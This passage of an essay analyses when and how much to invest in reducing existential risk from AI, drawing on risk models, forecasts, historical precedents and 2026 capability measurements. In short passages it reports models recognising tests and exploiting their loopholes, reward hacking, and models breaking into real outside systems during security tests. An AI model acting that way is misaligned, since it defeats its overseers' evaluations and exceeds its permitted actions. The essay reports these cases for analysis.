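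Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth *v*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

*v* × [(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …] = *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If the risk is 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

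Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without changing the risk in later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Survival brings this century's *v* as well as a future worth *v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*, which together come to *v* / *r*. The value of the reduction is therefore

*f* × *r* × *v* / *r* = *f* × *v*.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving it from 20% to 10% is ten times as likely to save humanity as halving it from 2% to 1%, but the future it saves is only a tenth as long, so both are worth half a century. A reduction of one percentage point, however, is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20% to 19% is worth a twentieth of a century, while going from 2% to 1% is worth half a century.

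Even under more optimistic assumptions, a higher risk doesn't strengthen the case for reducing it. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time from now, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495 times the value of the present century when the risk is 2%, but only 4.5 times when it is 20%. If every century has the same value, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century from now on is worth only five-ninths of a century.

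This result depends on counting the far future. If people count only the value of the present century, reducing the risk by a fraction *f* is worth *f* × *r* × *v*, which is ten times as much at 20% as at 2%. Jones's main results concern people already alive, so Thorstad's argument doesn't affect them. The value *f* × *v* can still be large. If a century contains ten billion lives, reducing its risk by 1% is worth as much as 100 million of them. Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk may be worthwhile for the sake of people alive today, but he disputes that it is astronomically more valuable than, say, reducing poverty.

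### The time of perils

The model's most doubtful assumption is that the risk stays the same forever. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a dangerous period after inventing powerful technology, and that those that survive become much safer. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and agrees that it could rescue the pessimists' case.

Let the dangerous period last *N* centuries, with risk *r* in each, and let *S* be the value of the safe future that follows. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth

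*f* × *v* × [1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*N*</sup>] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *S*.

The first part is at most *f* × *v*, but the second can be enormous because it includes the safe future. The table shows the value, in present centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20%.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
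|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The dangerous period therefore has to be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same chance every day for a year. The first should do a great deal to survive, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

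A higher risk makes action more valuable only up to a point, because the large second part of the formula is greatest when *r*, the risk per century, equals 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of centuries the danger lasts. That point is 50% per century if the danger lasts two centuries and 10% if it lasts ten.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect a short time of perils and finds none of them convincing. The first is that humanity will become wiser, but he says nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. Political unity, for example, would make governments care about more people, but the largest countries already contain over 15% of the world's population.

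A second reason comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model, in which extra consumption matters less to people as they become richer and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad thinks this is one of the best arguments for the hypothesis. But the risk in the model comes from consumption, while pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also direct them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists deny.

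The last reason is that people will settle other planets. This would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. A few colonists on Mars would probably not stop a hostile superintelligence that had conquered the Earth.

These are good objections to the usual arguments, but Thorstad sets aside the argument most relevant to a singularity. A superintelligence might end the time of perils, for example by giving a single authority the power to manage every other risk. Someone who expects this within the century believes that *N* is one. The value of reducing this century's risk is then proportional to the risk, as common sense suggests. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 200 centuries.

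Even if a singularity can happen only once, the value of making it safer depends on the other risks humanity faces. Suppose AI brings a single 10% risk of extinction this century, while other dangers bring a 10% risk in every century. Removing a tenth of the AI risk is then worth only about 0.09 of a century, because something else will probably destroy humanity before long. If the other dangers come to 0.1% per century, it is worth ten centuries. The argument therefore needs the other risks to be low already, or a successful transition to reduce them. A single authority powerful enough to guarantee that reduction might be the permanent dictatorship that MacAskill and Moorhouse fear.

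Even a brief measure can be valuable if the risk later falls. Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, adapts the model to single years and considers temporary measures, such as a law limiting computing power for AI, which a new government repeals after five years. Suppose the law halves a yearly extinction risk of 0.2229%, which adds up to 20% over a century. If the risk never falls, the law is worth 2.5 years of human existence at its present value. If the risk drops to 0.01% a year after the first century, and humanity can last at most 10,000 years, the same law is worth about 29 years.

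Nobody can observe the risk in future centuries, so this disagreement will be harder to resolve than the one about AI's growth. But some evidence could come fairly soon. If advanced AI makes it easier to stop engineered diseases than to create them, a short time of perils will look more plausible. If each new technology continues to help attackers more than defenders, the risk may stay high even after a singularity that goes well.

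## Whether warning will come in time, and what early work has been worth

The case for waiting in the earlier example assumed that in five years everyone would know whether a transition was coming. A real government might see no clear sign, or see one too late. Let *h* be the chance that it recognises a warning in time, and suppose that if it doesn't, it never starts its $5 billion programme. If the delay does no damage, waiting is worth $9.5 billion × *h* and starting now is worth $5 billion. Waiting is then better only if *h* is above about 53%. If the programme is only four-fifths as effective when it starts late, *h* has to be above 67%.

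Hanson expects problems to appear while AI systems are still weak enough for people to correct, which requires *h* to be high. The best-known argument that *h* is low is more about how people respond to warning signs than about whether those signs will appear.

### The fire alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first groups to study AI safety. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he predicts that until artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, people will never all agree that it is close and that it is time to act.

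Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time. Of eight groups of three, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time. He argues that nobody wants to look panicky, so people glance at the others, who are trying to look calm for the same reason. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but when it rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so people can leave without embarrassment.

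He argues that AI will only ever give ambiguous warning signs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. People outside the leading project know even less about how close it is to succeeding. AI researchers also can't judge how close advanced AI is by how hard their own work feels, because companies pay them to do whatever is still hard.

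Yudkowsky once asked a panel of experts, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one panelist named a score of 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a computer can tell what a pronoun refers to. A recent score had been between 50% and 60%. The forecast seems to have been right, but only narrowly. The best systems scored around 70% in early 2019 and passed 90% later that year.

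The historical examples are selective. People have also expected inventions far too early, as Good did when he thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century. So the examples show that an expert's feeling that a technology is far off is weak evidence, but they don't show that the technology is near. One reader compared the problem to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls. If AGI depended on a breakthrough with a 5% chance each year, a reasonable forecaster would say "twenty years" up to the year it happened.

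A government may not need a fire alarm, though. Suppose it puts the chance of a transition at 3%, then sees a result that is three times as likely if a transition is coming as if none is. The chance rises to about 8.5%, above the 5% at which the $5 billion programme passes the basic test. The government would then have good reason to act even if critics disputed what the result meant. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest against plans that need many people to agree at once, such as treaties.

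Another reader noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, and suggested that people could train themselves to respond to some chosen advance in AI. Conditional commitments are an attempt at this. Without such training, the record supports Yudkowsky. According to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, people once proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as signs that AGI was imminent, and AI has now done all of these without people generally agreeing that AGI was imminent. The explainer gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a possible alarm, and AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

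Even a warning sign that people agreed on might leave too little time to prepare. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would show human-level AI was approaching. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his argument holds only if there is ample time between these advances and human-level AI, and that other experts do not expect so long a gap.

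### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a related difficulty, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. A government that acts early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

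Acting early and waiting for clearer evidence both carry risks. Some early rules applied to AI models whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that they could also improve a model by letting it use more computing power while answering, so a model can become more capable without crossing the threshold. But waiting until tests give clear results may not work. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed before release.

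Models' ability to recognise tests is a serious problem for the expectation that weak systems will reveal what is wrong with strong ones. It doesn't refute that expectation, because researchers have noticed the behaviour, and that is itself a warning. But good test results prove less as models get better at recognising tests.

Laws that produce evidence can ease the dilemma. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had the dilemma as one of its starting points, and several jurisdictions have since begun to require developers to disclose safety information and report incidents. Such laws impose little burden if the danger turns out to be small. They can't help with a danger that first appears in a catastrophe, and somebody still has to act on the reports.

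### Fission, recombinant DNA and the climate

In 2015 Katja Grace wrote two case studies for MIRI on scientists who tried to prevent a danger before it arrived.

In 1933, twelve years before Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that an element which released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb possible. He didn't know which element would do this. He patented the idea in 1934 and tried to keep the patent from Germany by giving it to the British government. The War Office saw no need for secrecy, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936.

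The secret patent probably achieved little, because the missing piece was the fission of uranium, which chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 and soon published. Szilard then asked other physicists to stop publishing. Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%, which he called a remote possibility, and thought it cautious to play this down, whereas Szilard thought it cautious to assume that a chain reaction would happen. By the basic test Szilard was right, since a 10% chance of such a weapon was more than enough to justify precautions. Fermi gave way, but the effort to withhold results collapsed after a French group published its own in the spring of 1939.

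American physicists began to withhold papers in 1940, after war broke out in Europe. One unpublished result was that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists relied on scarce heavy water instead, though historians disagree about how much the secrecy contributed to this. So secrecy had its best chance of working only once people knew what to hide and had an obvious reason to hide it.

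Szilard's early thinking still had a large effect. He understood at once what fission meant, and he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein alerted President Roosevelt. That letter helped start the American bomb project. Szilard was able to act quickly because he had spent years preparing, but his actions hastened the development of the weapon he feared.

Grace's other case is the Asilomar conference. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create new pathogens. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The federal government issued guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents never happened, and the government relaxed the rules within a few years as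 evidence of safety accumulated.

Asilomar shows that researchers can restrain themselves before anyone has been hurt, and can loosen the restraints when they learn more. It is poor evidence for starting decades early, because biologists could already do the experiments they were restricting. Conditions were also unusually favourable, because relatively few laboratories did the work and many of them depended on public money. The leading AI developers, by contrast, are rival companies with large private investments.

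Warning of climate change came early, but most governments responded slowly. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The United Nations climate panel gave the same range in 2013, and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 degrees only in 2021. Anyone who postponed a decision in 1979 to wait for a better estimate would have learned almost nothing for 34 years. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but by 2023 annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher than in 1990.

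Yudkowsky would call this the "law of continued failure". People who ignore one clear warning, he argues, will probably mishandle the next, because whatever made them ignore the first is still there. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, since some governments did act. Their early subsidies for solar power helped cut the price of panels by more than 99% from the 1970s, which made later action much cheaper. But climate change builds up over decades, so late measures still prevent some of the damage, whereas the same delay before a fast transition could be fatal.

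We can't infer from these cases how often early action works, because people remember Szilard and Asilomar for being unusual. They do show that a warning that convinces a few experts may take years to produce a policy, even when the experts are right.

### What early AI safety work achieved

People now have about a decade of experience with early work on AI itself. Yudkowsky's essay cites research plans from 2014 to 2016 as proof that useful work was already possible.

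In one of them, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues described practical ways a learning system could go wrong. For example, a robot rewarded for seeing no mess might switch off its camera. Ten years later, AI models exploit loopholes in their tests in much the same way. The researchers had identified a real problem without knowing what the systems would look like, as Scott Alexander had argued people could. Nobody has fully solved it yet.

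MIRI's research has been less useful. Much of it concerned AI systems that could prove that improved versions of themselves would keep the same goals. One difficulty was a theorem in logic that makes it hard for a system to rely on the proofs of a successor as powerful as itself. The leading AI systems are now huge neural networks that learn from data, and their designers can prove little about them. MIRI later turned mainly to policy and public communication. Its mathematics might still matter for some future design, but so far it is the kind of waste that Ord predicted.

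The early research with the largest practical effect came in 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Five years later OpenAI used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. The work began partly as safety research, and it does make models more likely to do what people want. It also made them easier to sell, which helped set off the commercial race that now worries many safety researchers. Whether it was good preparation depends on how much sooner that race began because of it.

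Some of the clearest successes of early work were organisations. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has existed only since 2023, but its staff came from an older AI safety nonprofit, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). It would have been harder to set up a trusted evaluator in time for the models that needed evaluating without people who had already spent years on the subject.

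These examples give some support to Ord's low estimate of the value of specific research done in 2014. The method from 2017 is an exception, but its inventors were already experimenting with the kind of neural networks that companies later used. Nobody has counted the projects that produced nothing useful, so the examples don't show how often such research succeeds.

### When public attention came

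ChatGPT's release in late 2022 brought AI safety to wide public attention. A few months later, a LessWrong reader asked in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023) why nobody had spent the previous decade preparing arguments for the public, training people to speak to the media and placing allies in government. The reader thought twenty years was enough time to educate a whole generation of policy experts.

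Several participants rejected the premise. One argued that 20 years of groundwork had made existential risk from AI a respectable concern, with sympathetic newspaper articles and British government money for safety research. Another pointed to people who had prepared well, such as Jason Matheny, who had co-chaired the group that wrote the American government's 2016 AI research strategy. Others had started a newsletter, a YouTube channel and a journalism career devoted to the subject in 2017 and 2018. The field was tiny, so pulling technical researchers away to write media plans would have been a poor use of their time, and the plans would have gone out of date every couple of years.

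In 2022, a participant from the Center for AI Safety anticipated the change and switched from technical work to writing for the public. One paper was ready months before GPT-4's release in March 2023, but its author held it until then so that more people would notice it. This is some evidence for Hanson's view that people can prepare late, but this preparation required someone who already knew the subject and happened to predict the change correctly.

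A participant who worked at an AI company admitted to having expected public interest to grow gradually, and the field's demands to grow with it. When attention arrived suddenly, the field had no "huge asks" ready. Drafting a few ambitious proposals in advance would have taken little effort. But another participant warned against judging this in hindsight, because the field could have prepared for many other futures that never came.

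In 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured Ord's essay again and asked whether the movement had divided its resources well. One commenter hesitated to criticise a decade of marked success, but thought the movement still lacked the talent and power it needed and had repeatedly taken resources from projects that were helping it grow. Another thought that people who expect AI soon had too much influence on the discussion. The right answer still depends on when the transition comes. If it comes in 2040, the median in Ord's survey, a decade of growth will have left about 15 years for research, but if it comes in 2028, more of the research should have started sooner.

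### The warnings of 2026

The kind of substantial problem Hanson would wait for may now have appeared. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected a supposed simulation to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal this.

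Incidents like these can lead to action. OpenAI had its own in July, a hacking incident involving its agents and the AI platform Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, and the growth sped up significantly after the company's response to the incident. This is the sort of correction Hanson expects. It shows that one company reacted to a small accident, but not that the reaction was large enough or that the next accident will also be small.

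Measurements of what models can do are further evidence of warning. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

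These capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as the full title of their report adds. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, describes an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for a single new model, and the prediction already seemed much too conservative. But few of the available tasks were long enough to test that model properly, so the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the current trend, the time horizon would take about 13 months to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. METR's November figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so it is not directly comparable with Cotra's original prediction.

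Models also do worse when nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026) that a 50% success rate is a low standard. Witkin (2026) argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are unrealistic and its sample of human testers is small and biased.

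OpenAI's records suggest that the critics are partly right. In October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their time horizon on this work was probably under four hours. But they had improved quickly since March, when they succeeded at only 23% of these tasks. Over the same period, their success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that progress on real work looks much slower if one requires an 80% success rate. METR's chart is therefore good evidence of rapid improvement on well-defined tasks, but much weaker evidence about when AI could run a research project by itself.

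The most direct evidence about an intelligence explosion is also the hardest for outsiders to check. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research data and concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that researchers estimate AI's growing role in research could account for about 80% of the acceleration. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

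People who read the same findings drew very different conclusions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for automated research. That judgment depends on a doubling in speed, and METR's range includes values both above and below a doubling. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, responded that he was very worried humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months, according to the Swedish news site Omni's *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck* (2026). Mowshowitz was surprised that the acceleration had surprised so many people, including METR's own team. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted. There are many signs of danger, and the people closest to the work see the most of them, but no warning has been accepted by everyone.

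### Comparing lead times

A warning is useful only if people can finish responding before the danger arrives. Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the governor signed it in July 2026 and the audits begin in 2028, about 18 months later. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, growing 32-fold.

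This calculation assumes that the trend holds. Doubling every 3.6 months means a tenfold increase each year. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026) noted this pace early in the year and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once a training method behind much of the recent progress took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. From 2019 to 2025 the doubling time was closer to seven months. The table compares the two rates over three periods.

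| Process | Duration | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Illinois audits, from signature to start | 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| Recombinant DNA, from the first appeal to federal guidelines | 2 years | 100-fold | 11-fold |

If public models can do 27-hour tasks in November 2026, the faster rate would bring them to tasks of about nine working weeks by the start of 2028, and the slower rate to tasks of two and a half working weeks. These figures do not measure how dangerous the models would be, because the likelihood of a catastrophe does not rise in proportion to task length.

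The delay also harms some rules less than others. A duty to hire an independent auditor every year applies to whatever models exist in 2028, and auditors may need the time to learn how to test them, but a rule that listed particular tests in July 2026 might be useless by then. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl faced the same problem with the safety report, and began publishing updates between editions because the field was moving too fast for an annual report (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025).

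Governments can shorten some of these periods before any warning comes. The scientists at Asilomar reached an agreement seven months after the first appeal, partly because they already knew one another and the experiments. A government that has drafted its emergency rules, hired people who understand the tests and decided who may give the order could respond to an uncertain sign within weeks. A government that still has to draft its rules will need a much earlier warning, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that people will still be able to dispute a warning that early.

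## How to divide preparation between early and late dates

People may still be disputing the signs of a transition when it begins, so they have to choose their preparations before they know the date. Emergency rules for AI companies could matter a great deal in 2028 and be obsolete by 2060, while a new university department would achieve little by 2028 but perhaps a lot by 2060. The effort each date deserves depends on how likely it is and on how much other people will have done by then.

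### The dates people now expect

Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, partly because they concern different events. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if misaligned. He chose this event because most people would want their plans to produce results before it happens.

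The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records). Respondents forecast when most of the panel will agree that a commercial AI system can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this on at least 90% of each job's non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

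*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a narrower event, the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher, which is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, discussed the subject with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), a conversation hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had given his own forecast two weeks earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026).

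| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038, with an 80% chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, April and May 2026 | AI that outperforms professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% chance before 2100, and if so, median 2050 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
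| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same intelligence explosion | Over 50% |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

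Some of these forecasts are compatible. A company might automate its own research in 2027, while AI that can affordably replace every kind of office worker might still take many more years. But Erdil and Kokotajlo directly disagree about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power and data could keep making themselves more efficient until they achieved something like ten years' progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to make it likely.

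Patel changed his mind mainly because of AI's progress in mathematics. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI systems then solved hundreds of important problems, including a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He grants Ord's point that these systems have shown little sign of asking powerful new questions, but thinks this matters less in AI research, where companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model smarter. His argument is persuasive for experiments that researchers can score quickly, but less so for messier work. Naam points out that from June to October, the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably complete grew far more slowly than Kokotajlo's group had projected in its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

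The survey's median of 2050 assumes that the AI arrives this century. On the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance that it arrives before 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives before 2065. They put the chance of arrival this century at 80%, so the overall chance is roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The survey predates the results that changed Patel's mind, so the same experts might give earlier dates today.

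### Broad timelines

Ord argues that people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. Someone who is confident of a narrow range of dates has to assume that equally well-informed people see things less clearly, though this is as likely to be true of themselves. His second reason is that many forecasters have broad timelines of their own. In the distribution Ord cites, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

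Disagreement is a weaker reason for uncertainty for someone who has found a specific mistake in the other side's reasoning. But recent changes in forecasts support Ord. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026), the forecasters it tracks mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025. All those who changed their forecasts between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Forecasters should already have made any change they could predict, so these reversals suggest that nobody's date is very secure.

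A single predicted year is a poor guide to planning. Kokotajlo's distribution implied a 28% chance that the AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

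### Long timelines have become short

Toner (2025), in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, describes how much closer the expected dates have become. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that human-level AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years and that preparing could take just as long. Their opponents saw no evidence that it would arrive within 30 years and wanted to focus on existing problems such as bias and surveillance. Toner recalls a 2016 post of 8,500 words written to defend a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, industry leaders and traditional sceptics mostly expected it within three to twenty years. Erdil's median of 2040, only 14 years away, now counts as a long timeline.

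A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this was true only in the technology circles Toner knew. Two months earlier, a room full of computational physicists had laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. The physicists may have known little about the latest AI, though AI forecasters may also know little about physics. The later survey supports a milder version of the objection, since it gives about a 40% chance that AI meeting its definition will not arrive by 2065.

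Even so, the change weakens the case for waiting. The survey implies about a one in three chance of this AI within the next 20 years. If it would bring about a transition, the same probability applies to the $5 billion programme from the earlier examples, which could start now or in five years. At a 10% chance of a transition, waiting was better if at least 55% of the programme's effect would survive the delay, but at one in three, at least 90% has to survive. Hanson's argument for waiting was meant for a transition a century or more away, and few people who now publish forecasts think a transition that distant is likely.

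According to the expert forecasts in the survey, a transition after 2065 is about as likely as one before 2050, which is a reason to prepare for both.

### Why an unlikely early date can deserve more effort

An extra hour of work preparing for an early date can be worth more than one preparing for a late date, even when the early date is much less likely. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that this follows from three assumptions: people don't know when the danger will come, each extra unit of work achieves less than the one before, and many more people will work on the problem later.

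Suppose nobody knows whether making AI safe will take 10 units of work or 10 million, and every order of magnitude in between is equally likely. Raising the total work done from 100 units to 1,000 improves the chance of success by as much as raising it from 1,000 to 10,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total, so the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to the total.

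Suppose there is a 10% chance of an early transition, with 100 units of work done before it, and a 90% chance of a late one, with 10,000 units done before it. An extra unit of work aimed at the early date is worth 0.1 / 100, or 0.001. One aimed at the late date is worth 0.9 / 10,000, or 0.00009. Work aimed at the early date is therefore about 11 times as valuable, even though that date is only one-ninth as likely. The two would be equally valuable if the chance of an early transition were about 1%.

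Neglectedness, meaning how little work a problem receives compared with its importance, affects how to divide preparation between early and late dates. Only people alive today can prepare for a transition in the next few years, while later generations can also prepare for a distant one.

Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare the arrival of human-level AI within 20 years with its arrival in the 50 years after that. Their median estimate was that arrival was 0.22 times as likely in the early period as in the late one. But they thought that work done now would be 1.5 times as relevant to the early period, because of nearsightedness, and that the late problem would receive ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on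 the late one.

A second model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so adding 1% to the work done on a problem so far leaves the total 1% higher at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received. The median estimate was that the late problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This made work on the late problem about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models.

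The inputs are too uncertain to support a precise split. In the first model, work on the early problem is worth about an eighth as much as work on the late one if every quantity is set to its lowest estimate, and about 150 times as much if every quantity is set to its highest. Cotton-Barratt is right to draw the more modest conclusion that neither period is so much more important that people should ignore the other, and that an excellent opportunity in one will often be better than an ordinary one in the other.

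He also suspected that people would neglect the early period for a bad reason. If AI has a 1% chance of arriving soon and doesn't, people will probably look back and think the chance was close to zero. Few people want to spend 20 years on work that will probably look foolish afterwards.

### The same models in 2026

The models give a different result with today's forecasts. Ord's median is 2038, so he puts more than half of the probability within the next 20 years. Less than 40% falls in the following 50 years, because he leaves 10% for dates more than a century away. An early date is therefore at least 1.25 times as likely as a late one. If the other estimates from 2015 stay the same, work on the early problem is at least 19 times as valuable in the first model and 3.75 times as valuable in the second.

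But those other estimates have probably changed too. Ord thinks that governments and the rest of society hedge too little against an early transition. Hedging here means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. He thinks that professionals who already work on AI risk hedge strongly, and may even be betting on an early date. If people have done four times as much work on the early problem as on the late one, the second model gives 1.25 × 0.25, or about 0.31, so work on the late problem would be about three times as valuable as work on the early one.

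Cotton-Barratt and Ord can therefore recommend opposite changes without disagreeing about the theory, because the right change depends on what other people are doing. A government with no plan for the next three years should usually make one first, while a foundation in a field full of three-year plans may do more good by funding a fifteen-year plan.

The assumption about logarithms may also be wrong. If a problem needs at least 1,000 units of work before anyone makes useful progress, and an early date leaves time for only 100, one more unit aimed at the early date achieves nothing. Someone who agrees with Wei Dai that alignment needs a century of philosophy should not expect research to help much if AI arrives in 2028. They have more reason to support measures that delay the transition, and if they expect AI soon, such measures may be the most valuable preparation.

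### How much to spend now

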